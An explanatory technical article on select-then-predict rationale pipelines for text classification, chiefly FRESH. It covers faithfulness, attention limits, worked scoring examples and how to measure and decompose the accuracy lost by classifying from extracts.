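# Select-then-predict rationale pipelines and their cost in accuracy

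## What a select-then-predict pipeline is and why anyone would accept lower accuracy

A select-then-predict pipeline is a text classifier with two separately trained parts. A selector takes a short extract from the text, and a predictor assigns a label using only that extract. Researchers in natural language processing build these pipelines because the extract also helps explain the label by showing which words the predictor received.

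An invented 27-word film review reads, "The film opens in Lisbon and follows two brothers who inherit a hotel. The photography is lovely, but the plot drags and the ending is a cheat." The selector might keep only the last nine words, "the plot drags and the ending is a cheat". The predictor then receives only those words and labels them negative. They are the rationale, the part of the input that the system selects and shows as the explanation of its prediction. The rationale length is their share of the text, here a third.

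Dropping text can lower accuracy. A film reviewer may list complaints but still recommend the film for its photography, and a predictor that receives only the complaints will miss the praise. To measure the loss, researchers train a classifier of the same kind on whole texts, called the full-text model. The accuracy loss is the full-text model's score minus the predictor's score on the same test set. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) presented FRESH, the best-known pipeline design. On film reviews, the full-text model scored 0.95 and the best version of FRESH scored 0.94 with 30% of the words, a loss of one point. On single sentences from film reviews, the score fell from 0.90 with the full text to 0.81 with 20% of the words.

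These scores are macro F1. For each class, precision is the share of texts given that label that actually belong to the class, and recall is the share of texts in the class that are given the label. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), and macro F1 averages it over the classes with equal weight, which matters when one answer is common. *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues, 2019) has a three-way task in which "no significant difference" was the right answer to 42% of the test questions. Always giving that answer yielded a macro F1 of only 0.195, because F1 was zero for the other two classes.

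### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

A full-text model can also be explained. After training, a separate method gives each word an importance score, which estimates the word's influence on the output, and a heatmap colours the words by score. *UNIREX* (2021) points out that this kind of post hoc extraction cannot lower task performance, because training is already over.

The words a model highlights may not show why it made its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that earlier papers had often treated as one. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the prediction. They worry that a judge who consults a model's forecast of reoffending could mistake a convincing but unfaithful explanation for the model's actual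 grounds. User studies will not reveal this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the highlights look more convincing when the answer is right, even though they have no connection with how the model decided.

Measurements also show that the words that best match human judgment are not always the ones that most affect a classifier's output. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) scored the words of film reviews in two ways for the same classifier. One used attention weights, the numbers by which the network mixes information between words. The other used LIME, a method that runs the classifier on many altered copies of a text and fits a simple model to the results. The attention scores agreed better with gold rationales,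 the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence. Their agreement was 0.417 out of 1, against 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random scores. But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence in its label by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for the words that attention ranked highest.

Deletion tests are proxies for faithfulness, since nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem, because different proxies rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

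### Why a heatmap does not show what a transformer used

Most of the full-text models in this literature are transformers, the type of neural network that includes BERT and today's large language models. A transformer starts with one vector, a list of numbers, for each word. Each layer then recomputes the vector at every position using a weighted sum of the vectors at all positions, and these weights are called attention weights. The standard BERT model has twelve such layers. In the review above, the vector at "drags" can already include information from "plot", "lovely" and "Lisbon" after the first layer. A high attention weight on that position in a late layer therefore means that the model used this mixture, but a heatmap displays the weight as if it belonged to the word "drags" alone. Jain and colleagues call such heatmaps misleading for this reason.

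Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this blending in BERT on 408 short texts. For each internal vector, they computed how strongly it responds to a small change in each input word, as a share of the total response. The word at the vector's own position had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other word was the largest contributor at 30% of positions.

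However, they also found that a linear map, learned from examples, could recover the original word from 93% of the final-layer vectors. So a vector usually retains enough information to identify the word it started from. This result doesn't show how much information the vector carries about the other words, which affects how a heatmap should be read.

Brunner and colleagues also proved that attention weights are not unique. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. A head's output is AT, where A is the matrix of its attention weights and T is the matrix of transformed word vectors. If the text has n tokens (words or pieces of words) and the head has width d, then T has rank at most d. Once n exceeds d + 1, there are non-zero matrices B whose rows sum to zero and for which BT = 0. Adding a small enough multiple of B to A gives another valid set of weights with exactly the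 same output. BERT's heads have a width of 64, so for any text of more than 65 tokens, infinitely many sets of weights would give the same prediction as the set the model computes.

These arguments count most against attention. Gradients with respect to the input words do follow influence through all the mixing, but only for small changes to the text, and DeYoung and colleagues note that they can behave counterintuitively. Plain averages of attention over heads are unreliable, but Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, used deletion experiments to learn how much weight to give each head, and their scores matched those of methods that need many deletions per text. According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), raw attention is still a common debugging tool even though it grows more diffuse in deeper layers. Even the best of these scores only estimates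 which words influenced a model that had the whole text available.

### What hiding the text settles

A pipeline makes the estimate unnecessary. The selector turns the text x into a rationale r, and the predictor computes the label from r alone, so any two texts with the same rationale must get the same label. Changing "lovely" to "dull" in the film review leaves the label negative as long as the selector still passes on the same nine words, however complicated the predictor is. The predictor's layers still blend words, but only those nine. Jain and colleagues call this property faithfulness by construction.

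The predictor is limited to the nine selected words only if it receives the words themselves and encodes them with its own parameters. If it reused the selector's internal vectors for those words, it would also receive information from the rest of the review, because the selector blends surrounding context into each word's vector. DeYoung and colleagues treat such models as inherently faithful on the condition that the two modules are independent.

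Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting any claim of inherent interpretability without checking it, and people once made that claim about attention. The claim for the pipeline holds up better because it is narrow. It covers only which words the predictor could read, not why the selector chose them or how the predictor used them.

For some purposes, knowing which words the predictor read is worth a few points of accuracy. Jain and colleagues mention the need to know whether a model uses a sensitive feature such as gender. A pale colour on the word "she" in a heatmap doesn't settle this, but if a pipeline's rationale omits the word, the predictor did not read it. Short extracts also save time for people who classify documents themselves. Jain and colleagues showed annotators one unbroken extract from each of 100 film reviews, and the majority chose the right label for 92 of them.

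### From joint training to FRESH

The two-part design for neural text classifiers goes back to *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016). They trained a selector and a predictor together on beer reviews with star ratings, aiming for rationales that were short but sufficient for the prediction. In their example, the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" supports five stars for appearance. Without marked phrases to learn from, the system minimised the squared error of the predicted rating plus penalties on the number of words kept and the number of breaks between kept and dropped words. For appearance, 96% of the selected words came from sentences that annotators had assigned to that aspect, compared with 81% for a model that picked words by attention weight.

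Training the selector and predictor jointly proved fragile. Keeping or dropping a word is a yes-or-no choice, so gradients cannot flow from the predictor's error back to the selector, and a text of n words has 2ⁿ possible selections, too many to sum over. Lei and colleagues therefore used REINFORCE, which samples a few selections per text and shifts the selector towards those with lower loss, but its gradient estimates vary widely from sample to sample. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) observe in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* that without a penalty on length, the selector can pass on the whole text. They replaced the yes-or-no choice with a random variable that often equals exactly 0 or 1 but still lets gradients through. With about 40% of the words, their method reached 45.8% accuracy on a five-class sentiment task, against 42.2% for the sampling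 method and 47.4% for the full text. But when Jain and colleagues rebuilt both systems on BERT, both tended to select everything or nothing. Over five random starting points, Lei and colleagues' design scored between 0.49 and 0.83 on two-class sentence sentiment with unbroken extracts, while FRESH with attention scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.82.

Jointly trained systems like these are called end-to-end rationale models, and work on them continues, for example in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025). Usage varies, and *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) counts them as select-then-predict models too.

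Lehman and colleagues trained the two parts separately. Their system had to decide from a full article on a clinical trial, about 4,200 words long, whether a treatment had significantly raised an outcome, significantly lowered it, or made no significant difference. Doctors marked the supporting passages, one network learned to find sentences containing them, and another learned to answer from those sentences. The pipeline reached a macro F1 of 0.42, against 0.52 for the best model that read the whole article. But a network given the doctors' passages directly reached 0.74, so evidently short extracts were not a handicap in themselves, and the main difficulty was finding the right ones. The annotation was also expensive, at about $1.84 in doctors' fees to write, answer and check each of more than 10,000 questions.

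In *Why do you think that?*, Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020) describe how builders at this point had to choose between paying for marked evidence and training a system that gradients do not pass through. Their own model avoids this choice by solving the task from each sentence separately and learning which sentence served best. FRESH, from the same year, kept the separate training but did not need marked evidence. An ordinary full-text classifier supplies importance scores, a simple rule turns the scores into extracts, and a new classifier learns from the extracts alone. The scores may even come from attention, with all the defects described above, because they are used only to select the extract. A bad score can lower accuracy, but the predictor still reads only the extract.

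### The datasets

Experiments on the loss of accuracy reuse the same collections of English texts. In the table, the average lengths for SST and AG News come from Jain and colleagues, and the others come from DeYoung and colleagues.

| Dataset | Task | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SST | Sentiment of single sentences from film reviews | 17 |
| AG News | Topic of a news item: science, sports, business or world | 30 |
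| Movies | Sentiment of whole film reviews | 774 |
| MultiRC | Whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true | 303 |
| FEVER | Whether a source text supports or refutes a claim | 327 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia text | 3,583 |
| Evidence Inference | Effect of a treatment, as reported in a clinical trial article | 4,761 |
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 |
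| CoS-E | Multiple-choice questions that call for common sense | 28 |

IMDB (film reviews) and Yelp (reviews of local businesses) also serve as sentiment tasks. The seven datasets from Movies downwards come with gold rationales, but SST and AG News do not. Evidence Inference has an abstract-only version and a full-article version. Jain and colleagues used only the abstracts, which average 349 tokens, so their scores are not comparable with scores on the full articles.

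## Building the pipeline step by step

FRESH stands for Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding, where saliency is another word for importance. The full-text classifier that supplies the importance scores is called the support model. Building the pipeline takes six steps:

1. Train the support model on full texts and their labels.
2. Use it to give every word of every text an importance score.
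3. Cut a rationale of k words out of each text according to the scores.
4. Pair each rationale with the label of the text it came from, which makes a new dataset.
5. Train a new classifier, the predictor, on this dataset.
6. For an unseen text, repeat steps 2 and 3 and give the rationale to the predictor.

Step 1 is to train an ordinary classifier, starting from a network such as BERT that has already learned from large amounts of general text. BERT puts a special classification token in front of every text. After the last layer, a small output layer computes a probability for each label from that token's vector. This network can also serve as the full-text model used to measure the accuracy loss, because that model is the same kind of classifier.

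### Scoring every word

Jain and colleagues tested two scorers. The attention scorer uses the weights that the classification token places on the other tokens, taken from the penultimate layer, which is the eleventh of twelve in standard BERT. Each attention head h in that layer has its own weight aₕ(j) for token j. BERT also splits uncommon words into pieces and treats each piece as a token, so one word can have several weights per head. The score of a word w averages over the H heads and adds up the pieces:

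s(w) = Σⱼ (1/H) Σₕ aₕ(j)

Here j runs over the pieces of w, and h over the heads. Suppose that BERT splits "unfunny" into "un" and "funny", and that the layer has only two heads. If the heads give "un" weights of 0.06 and 0.12, its average is 0.09. If they give "funny" 0.16 and 0.10, its average is 0.13, and the word's score is the sum, 0.22. Attention weights are never negative, so summing over pieces favors words that BERT splits into many pieces, which are mostly rare words.

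The gradient scorer measures how much the support model's output would change if a word's input vector changed slightly. Let x(w) be that vector, which has 768 numbers in standard BERT, and let p be the probability of the label that the support model predicts. The gradient ∂p/∂x(w) is then also a vector of 768 numbers, one rate of change for each number in x(w). To rank words, one needs a single number per word, and there are several ways to get it. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work for this score and print no formula. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, which later rebuilt FRESH, includes a scorer that multiplies the input by its gradient. Summed over the numbers in the vector, this gives

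s(w) = x(w) · ∂p/∂x(w)

If vectors had only two numbers, with x(w) = (0.5, −1.0) and a gradient of (0.2, −0.3), the word's score would be 0.5 × 0.2 + (−1.0) × (−0.3) = 0.4. This is a rough estimate of how far p would fall if the word's vector were replaced with zeros. A word that counts against the predicted label gets a negative score and ranks at the bottom. The length of the gradient vector or the attention weights can also serve as scores, but neither has a sign, so a word of praise in a negative review can rank as high as a complaint.

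Neither scorer needs the true label. The gradient scorer uses the label that the support model predicts, so it works the same way on training texts and on the new texts that the predictor has to handle.

### Cutting out the rationale

Take an invented sentence from a negative review, "The cast is charming but the script is painfully unfunny", with invented attention scores:

| The | cast | is | charming | but | the | script | is | painfully | unfunny |
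|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The builder sets k as a share of the text's length. At 30%, the rationale has three of the ten words.

The top-k rule keeps the three highest-scoring words wherever they appear. These are "unfunny" (0.22), "charming" (0.20) and "painfully" (0.15). In their original order, they form the rationale "charming painfully unfunny".

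The contiguous rule keeps the unbroken three-word span with the highest total score. A ten-word sentence has eight such spans. The best is "is painfully unfunny", with 0.04 + 0.15 + 0.22 = 0.41, and the next best is "is charming but", with 0.33. The word "is" is included despite its low score because it stands next to two high-scoring words.

At 20%, the rationale has two words. The top-k rule keeps "charming" and "unfunny", while the contiguous rule keeps "painfully unfunny", whose total of 0.37 beats the 0.30 of "charming but". The predictor therefore receives one of these four strings:

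| Rationale length | Top-k | Contiguous |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | charming unfunny | painfully unfunny |
| 30% | charming painfully unfunny | is painfully unfunny |

BERT adds its special tokens around the string and numbers the positions from the beginning, so the predictor has no information about where the words stood or how many are missing. "Charming unfunny" contains one word of praise and one complaint, and without the "but" nothing indicates which one decided the reviewer's verdict. "Painfully unfunny" clearly points to the right label here, but it would point to the same label even if the reviewer had gone on to recommend the film for its cast.

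Both rules keep the same share of every text. Jain and colleagues also consider a global cut, which applies one threshold across the dataset, so rationale length can vary from text to text.

### Training the predictor and using it

Step 4 replaces the text with the rationale and keeps the true label from the original dataset, even where the support model predicted something else. With the contiguous rule at 30%, the example becomes the text "is painfully unfunny" with the label "negative".

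Step 5 trains a new predictor instead of letting the support model classify the extracts, because the support model learned from whole texts and strings like "charming painfully unfunny" are unlike anything in its training data. In *ERASER*, DeYoung and colleagues measured how much a full-text classifier's confidence in its label changed when it received only the words with the highest attention scores, averaging over extracts of 1% to 50% of the words. Confidence fell by 0.097 on film reviews and by 0.583 on e-SNLI, where the texts are single sentences. Some of this fall must come from missing information, which no training can restore. The rest comes from the unfamiliar form of the input, which a new predictor can learn to handle by training on thousands of such fragments.

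In step 6, the support model processes the whole new text, the rule extracts the rationale, and the predictor classifies that rationale. The pipeline outputs the predictor's label, which may differ from the support model's. The pipeline must therefore run two networks, though the second processes only a short string. Unlike attention scores, gradient scores also require a backward pass through the support model.

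In the code that Jain and colleagues published, the scorer writes its scores to a file, and a separate program reads that file and cuts the rationales. Someone who wants to try a different cutting rule can start from the saved scores without rerunning the support model.

### A plain rule or a trained tagger

So far the selector has been a rule applied to the support model's scores. FRESH also has a version with a trained tagger, a third network that marks each word as keep or drop. The tagger trains on the rule's selections. For the contiguous three-word rationale above, the targets are 0 for the first seven words and 1 for the last three. Once trained, the tagger can select words in new texts without the support model, and the predictor trains on the tagger's extracts.

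In Jain and colleagues' experiments, the tagger did not improve results by itself, which is unsurprising because it is trained only on the rule's output.

The tagger is useful because it can also learn from people. Annotators can mark the evidence in training texts. A rule that relies on the support model's scores cannot use these marks, but a tagger can learn from them and apply what it has learned to later texts, which nobody marks. The published code has a setting for the amount of human supervision, and Jain and colleagues ran it at 0, 20, 50 and 100%.

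Larger models can also supply the marks. In *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports*, Gupta, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that flags suspected overdoses from the reports investigators write at the scene. Experts had listed relevant features, such as injection equipment at the scene or a history of opioid use, but nobody had marked the sentences that mentioned them. So three large language models judged every sentence for every feature, and a majority vote determined each label. A much smaller network, Clinical-ModernBERT, learned to reproduce these labels and served as the tagger, selecting every sentence that supported at least one feature.

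A separately trained predictor then classified each death from the selected sentences. With Llama-3.1-8B as the predictor, macro F1 was 0.778, against 0.811 for the same model trained on full reports. With Qwen3-8B the scores were 0.765 and 0.766, which is almost no loss, but Qwen3-8B was also weaker than Llama-3.1-8B on full reports. The best score, 0.831, came from a predictor that received both the selected sentences and the full report. That predictor can use any part of the report, so the selected sentences are no longer faithful by construction.

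Gupta and colleagues also describe a case in which the tagger caused the mistake. In a death certified as an overdose, the tagger passed on the statements that no illicit drugs were found and that, according to the family, the person was not known to use drugs or alcohol. The predictor classified the death as not an overdose, which was reasonable given those sentences. A reviewer who checks the rationale before the prediction might catch such an error. The marks from the three language models were also noisy, with agreement of 0.361 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tagger became more accurate when experts corrected its training labels.

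### Encoders, long texts and questions

A classifier's encoder is the pretrained network at its base. Jain and colleagues used standard BERT for SST, AG News and Movies. They used RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer pretraining, for MultiRC, and SciBERT, which was pretrained on scientific papers, for Evidence Inference. They also rebuilt the rival joint models on these encoders, so a better encoder does not explain a difference between two systems on the same dataset.

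Jain and colleagues report that they trained only the top two layers of each encoder and left the others as pretraining had set them. In standard BERT, those two layers hold about 14 million of the 110 million parameters. The attention scores come from the penultimate layer, so they are computed with weights that have adapted to the task. Training only two layers also limits how far a network can adapt to unusual input. The predictor reads fragments, which differ more from ordinary prose than full texts do, so the restriction could hurt it more than the full-text model and make the accuracy loss larger than it would be with full training.

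Long texts, by contrast, can make the accuracy loss look smaller. BERT has position vectors for only 512 tokens, while the average review in Movies has 774. Jain and colleagues staggered the position numbers so that neighbouring tokens share one (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3) and a longer text fits within the limit. For Movies they also used a bidirectional LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a sequence word by word in both directions. The full-text model and the support model need such workarounds, but the predictor mostly does not, because 30% of an average review is only about 232 tokens. Any harm from the workarounds therefore lowers the full-text score, against which the loss is measured.

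DeYoung and colleagues handled long reviews differently, restarting the position numbers whenever a text exceeded the limit and connecting the parts with an LSTM on top. Their full-text model scored 0.970 on Movies, while Jain and colleagues report 0.95 for theirs. The gap is only about four reviews in a test set of 200, but it is twice FRESH's one-point loss on this dataset.

In MultiRC and Evidence Inference, each text comes with a question. The selector removes words only from the text, so the predictor receives the whole question along with the rationale and can infer part of the answer from the question. Lehman and colleagues tested this by training a network on questions about clinical trials without the articles. It reached a macro F1 of 0.472, while a similar network with access to the articles, but without attention, reached 0.440. Their explanation is that some types of treatment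 tend to produce significant results and others do not. A good score on such a task therefore does not prove that the rationale contained the evidence.

### Training on human evidence and testing on machine evidence

Lehman and colleagues trained their selector on passages that doctors had marked, counting a sentence as evidence if it contained any marked word. For the ERASER benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues rebuilt this pipeline and added a version, BERT-to-BERT, with a BERT network at each stage.

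The first BERT network learns to tell marked sentences from unmarked ones, which are randomly redrawn for every pass through the data. The second learns to predict the label from the marked sentences. The two networks share no parameters, so the predictor's access to the text is as limited as in FRESH. Unlike in FRESH, the predictor trains only on evidence that a person chose, but on new texts it receives whatever the first network chooses. DeYoung and colleagues call this a type of teacher forcing, which means training one stage on the correct output of the previous stage instead of its actual output.

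A mistake by the selector can lead the predictor to a wrong answer. Suppose the question is whether a drug reduced pain, and the selector picks a sentence reporting that the drug reduced blood pressure. Every training sentence with the word "reduced" was about the outcome in question, so training did little to teach the predictor to check the outcome. It will probably answer that the drug reduced pain.

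In *Evidence Inference 2.0*, DeYoung, Lehman and colleagues (2020) measured how much imperfect selection lowers the performance of a BERT-to-BERT pipeline. They expanded the clinical trial dataset by 25% and used an encoder with extra pretraining on biomedical papers. Their selector scores every sentence in the article and passes the highest-scoring one to the predictor. The pipeline reached a macro F1 of 0.780, compared with 0.843 when the predictor received a sentence that doctors had marked and 0.851 when it received a whole marked passage.

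This gap of six to seven points has two possible causes, and the experiment doesn't separate them. Sometimes the selected sentence does not contain the answer, so training the predictor differently would not help much. In other cases the sentence contains usable evidence, but in a form the predictor did not see in training, and only this part of the gap is due to the mismatch.

The gap is smaller than the selector's accuracy at identifying evidence might suggest, which was only 65 to 67%, depending on the answer. Incomplete annotations may partly explain this. DeYoung and colleagues note that the original annotations are not always exhaustive. An article can report the same result in several places, so a sentence that counts as a selection error may still answer the question.

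The experiments in *Evidence Inference 2.0* also show that the question helps mostly in finding the right sentence. Leaving out the question lowered the pipeline's score from 0.780 to 0.510, but only from 0.843 to 0.797 when the predictor received a marked sentence.

FRESH avoids the mismatch by running the same selector on the training texts and on new texts. If the selector often picks sentences about the wrong outcome, the predictor trains on such sentences, paired with the true labels, and can learn to give them less weight. The same holds when the tagger has learned from human marks, because the predictor still trains on the tagger's extracts, not the marks themselves. However, FRESH cannot recover evidence that the selector dropped.

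Even in FRESH, the support model's scores may pick out the right words slightly more reliably in the training texts than in new ones, because the model has already learned the training texts' labels. One remedy would be to divide the training texts into parts and score each part with a support model trained on the others, but this means training several support models.

The same problem can arise when explanations are written as free text rather than extracted from the input. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) trained a predictor on explanations written by people, then tested it on explanations generated by two kinds of model. The mismatch was useful in this case because keeping the predictor fixed made it possible to compare how well the different explanations conveyed the label.

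A supervised pipeline can score low for reasons other than the mismatch. On Movies, BERT-to-BERT scored 0.860, while the joint design of Lei and colleagues, also trained with human marks, scored 0.914. DeYoung and colleagues suspect that the amount of text explains the gap, since their pipeline can select only sentences, while the joint model can select any subset of the words.

### What the training costs

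FRESH requires training two networks if the selector is a plain rule, and three if it is a tagger. Each network is trained in an ordinary supervised run, for which Jain and colleagues used 20 passes through the training data. The joint design of Lei and colleagues trains its selector and predictor in a single run, but the builder cannot set the rationale length directly. The builder can only choose a weight λ₁ for the penalty on words kept and a weight λ₂ for the penalty on breaks, and sees the resulting length only after training. Jain and colleagues searched over the two weights with 20 training runs and still often missed the target length. Each run trains two BERT networks, so the search trained 40 networks, compared with two or three for FRESH.

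The difference grows when a builder compares several settings. In FRESH, the same support model can be used with both scorers, both cutting rules and any rationale length, so only the predictor needs retraining. Testing two scorers with two rules takes one support model and four predictors, and the predictors train quickly because their texts are short. In the joint design, a new target length requires new values of λ₁ and λ₂.

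This advantage does not hold against every joint model. Bastings and colleagues' design can adjust the penalty during training to reach a chosen length, and Jain and colleagues needed no search for it. In that case, the stronger argument against joint training is its instability. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) also warns that information can leak between the selector and the predictor. For example, a selector could learn to keep a comma whenever the review is positive and a full stop whenever it is negative. The predictor would then get the label right from a rationale that is meaningless to a human reader.

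The comparison in FRESH may still have put the joint models at a slight disadvantage, because it rebuilt them on BERT. When *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* compared FRESH with the design of Bastings and colleagues, it used BERT for FRESH but a bidirectional LSTM for the joint model. The paper's stated reason is that the LSTM performed at least as well as BERT versions of that model, even after tuning.

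## Measuring the accuracy price correctly

The accuracy loss is the price of a pipeline's guarantee. If F is the full-text model's score and P is the predictor's score on the same test texts, then

price = F − P

A point matters more on a hard task than on an easy one, because a full-text model that scores only slightly better than guessing has less to lose. A relative version therefore divides the price by the full-text model's margin over M, the score for always giving the most common label:

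relative price = (F − P) / (F − M)

M must use the same metric as F and P. In SST, half of the test sentences are positive. Always answering "positive" gives that class an F1 of 0.67 and the other class an F1 of 0, so M is 0.33 in macro F1. In MultiRC, 57% of the proposed answers in the test set are false, so always answering "false" gives an M of 0.36.

With attention scores and contiguous rationales, Jain and colleagues' predictor scored 0.81 on SST, against 0.90 for the full text, and 0.63 on MultiRC, against 0.68. The drop is nine points on SST and five on MultiRC, but the relative price is about 16% on both (0.09/(0.90 − 0.33) and 0.05/(0.68 − 0.36)). Someone deciding whether to deploy a pipeline needs the drop in points, which roughly indicates how many extra errors to expect. The relative price is better for comparing tasks, although it becomes unstable when F is close to M.

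### Why an ideal full-text classifier never loses

Shortening a text cannot add information about its label. A full-text classifier could run a pipeline's selector internally, ignore the other words and apply the same predictor, which would give it the same score as the pipeline. The best possible full-text classifier must therefore score at least as well as the pipeline on any metric.

Information theory leads to the same conclusion and identifies what the pipeline loses. Let X be the text, R the rationale and Y the label. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, and I(Y; X | R) measures how much X still adds once R is known. The information that X and R jointly carry about Y can be expanded in two ways:

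I(Y; X, R) = I(Y; X) + I(Y; R | X) = I(Y; R) + I(Y; X | R)

The selector computes R from X alone, so R adds nothing once X is known, and I(Y; R | X) = 0. Therefore

I(Y; X) − I(Y; R) = I(Y; X | R) ≥ 0

The loss is the information about the label that the dropped words would add to the rationale. The argument applies to any selector that doesn't use the label, even one that picks words at random, but not to human annotators who know the label when they mark the evidence.

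### Why measured prices are sometimes negative

Real full-text models fall short of this ideal, so a pipeline can outscore them. One reason is limited training data. Movies has only 1,600 training reviews, and they are long, so many words will correlate with one label by chance. A classifier that receives less text has fewer of these chance patterns to learn.

Truncated inputs can have a much larger effect. In *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020) gave their "full-text" model at most 512 tokens, roughly a tenth of an average article in Evidence Inference. They chose one window per article by TF-IDF, a measure of word overlap with the question that gives rare words more weight. This model scored 52.1 out of 100 and a BERT-to-BERT pipeline scored 70.8, so the measured accuracy loss was −18.7 points. The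 pipeline had two other advantages, evidence marked by doctors and an encoder pretrained on scientific papers.

Distracting text can also mislead a full-text model, especially on unfamiliar material. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* compares two LSTM systems trained on IMDB film reviews and tested on Yelp business reviews. The full-text LSTM reached a macro F1 of 41.0, while the joint model of Bastings and colleagues reached 47.2 using about 3% of the words. The full-text LSTM had probably learned patterns specific to film reviews. However, a full-text BERT model reached 91.0 on the same test, so the joint model's advantage mostly reflects a weak baseline.

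### Separating brevity from poor selection

A positive price can have two causes. The rationale may be too short to settle the label, or the selector may have picked the wrong words. A third model, trained and tested on gold rationales, helps to tell them apart. If its score is G, then

F − P = (F − G) + (G − P)

F − G is the accuracy a model loses when it receives only the evidence that people marked, and G − P is the further accuracy it loses when a machine selects the evidence instead.

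Paranjape and colleagues measured all three scores on five ERASER tasks. Their selector is a BERT network that gives each sentence j a probability θⱼ of being kept, and their predictor assigns the label from the kept sentences. The two train jointly to minimise

L = −log q(y | kept sentences) + β Σⱼ KL(θⱼ ‖ π)

The prediction term, −log q, falls as the predictor gives a higher probability q to the true label y, and training averages it over random draws of which sentences to keep. The other term is a penalty on departures from π, the share of sentences that the builder wants to keep:

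KL(θ ‖ π) = θ ln(θ/π) + (1 − θ) ln((1 − θ)/(1 − π))

With π = 0.25, the penalty is 0 at θ = 0.25, 0.14 at θ = 0.05 and 0.95 at θ = 0.9. Training therefore raises a sentence's probability to 0.9 only if this lowers the prediction term enough to offset the penalty. The approach takes its name from the information bottleneck, the principle of finding a representation that contains little information about the input but much about the label.

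At test time, the system keeps the sentences with the highest probabilities, up to 20% for FEVER, BoolQ and Evidence Inference, 25% for MultiRC and 40% for Movies. The table gives weighted F1, in which each class counts in proportion to its frequency, averaged over five random seeds. The last three columns are calculated by subtraction.

| Dataset | Full text (F) | Gold (G) | Selected (P) | Brevity (F − G) | Selection (G − P) | Price (F − P) |
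|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.5 | 91.8 | 84.7 | −2.3 | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| MultiRC | 66.8 | 76.6 | 62.1 | −9.8 | 14.5 | 4.7 |
| Movies | 91.0 | 97.0 | 84.0 | −6.0 | 13.0 | 7.0 |
| BoolQ | 65.6 | 85.9 | 65.2 | −20.3 | 20.7 | 0.4 |
| Evidence Inference | 52.1 | 71.7 | 46.3 | −19.6 | 25.4 | 5.8 |

On MultiRC, the full-text model scored 66.8 and the pipeline scored 62.1, a loss of 4.7 points. Poor selection, not brevity, causes this loss. The gold model scored 76.6, a gain of 9.8 points over the full-text model, even though the gold rationales are shorter than the machine's, at about 17% of the text. The loss from selection is therefore 76.6 − 62.1 = 14.5 points. The selected sentences also overlapped little with the gold rationales, with a word-level F1 of 24.9 out of 100.

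The other four tasks follow the same pattern, as did Lehman and colleagues' original pipeline for clinical trials.

A small loss in accuracy does not prove that the selector found the right passage. On BoolQ, the pipeline scored only 0.4 points below the full-text model, but the gold model scored about 20 points higher than both, so the full-text model also made poor use of the evidence.

### Limits of the comparison

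The drop in accuracy shown in the table comes from joint training as well as selection. The gold model's predictor learned from fixed, clean evidence, while the other predictor learned from selections that kept changing. In a side experiment, Paranjape and colleagues let the system learn π itself, and one version kept 96% of the sentences in FEVER. It scored 88.5 on the development set, compared with 90.5 for the full-text model. The missing 4% is unlikely to explain that two-point difference. A cleaner test would freeze the trained selector and train a new predictor on its output, as FRESH does.

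The system was also tuned for overlap with gold rationales rather than for accuracy. Different settings might have produced a higher P and a smaller loss in accuracy.

Another problem is that human-marked evidence can reveal the label. DeYoung and colleagues report that in e-SNLI, which is not among the five tasks, annotators could mark words only in the second sentence of a neutral pair, where one sentence neither follows from nor contradicts the other. For the other two labels, they had to mark at least one word in the first sentence. A model could therefore recognise neutral pairs just from the lack of marks in the first sentence. In Movies, annotators marked passages that support the review's label, so the gold rationale of a negative review may contain the complaints and leave out the praise. This may partly explain the gold model's 97.0.

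MultiRC is safer because its annotators tied the evidence to the question, not to the proposed answer. The same passage accompanies both true and false answers, so a model cannot tell from the passage alone whether an answer is true. The conclusion about MultiRC is therefore stronger than the one about Movies.

The results for Evidence Inference are the hardest to interpret. The TF-IDF windows contained the gold evidence in only 51.8% of cases. In the rest, no selector could have found it, so the TF-IDF filter may be responsible for much of the 25.4-point loss. The gold scores for BoolQ and Evidence Inference are also uncertain. The test results list them as 85.9 and 71.7, but the development results list 71.65 and 85.39, so one of the two tables has probably swapped them. Swapping the test scores would change the sizes of the losses but not their signs.

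### Controls for a sound measurement

The full-text model and the predictor should use the same encoder and be tuned equally carefully. Otherwise the accuracy price includes the difference between the two networks. In the Yelp test above, the same joint-design score is 6.2 points above the full-text LSTM's and 43.8 points below the full-text BERT's.

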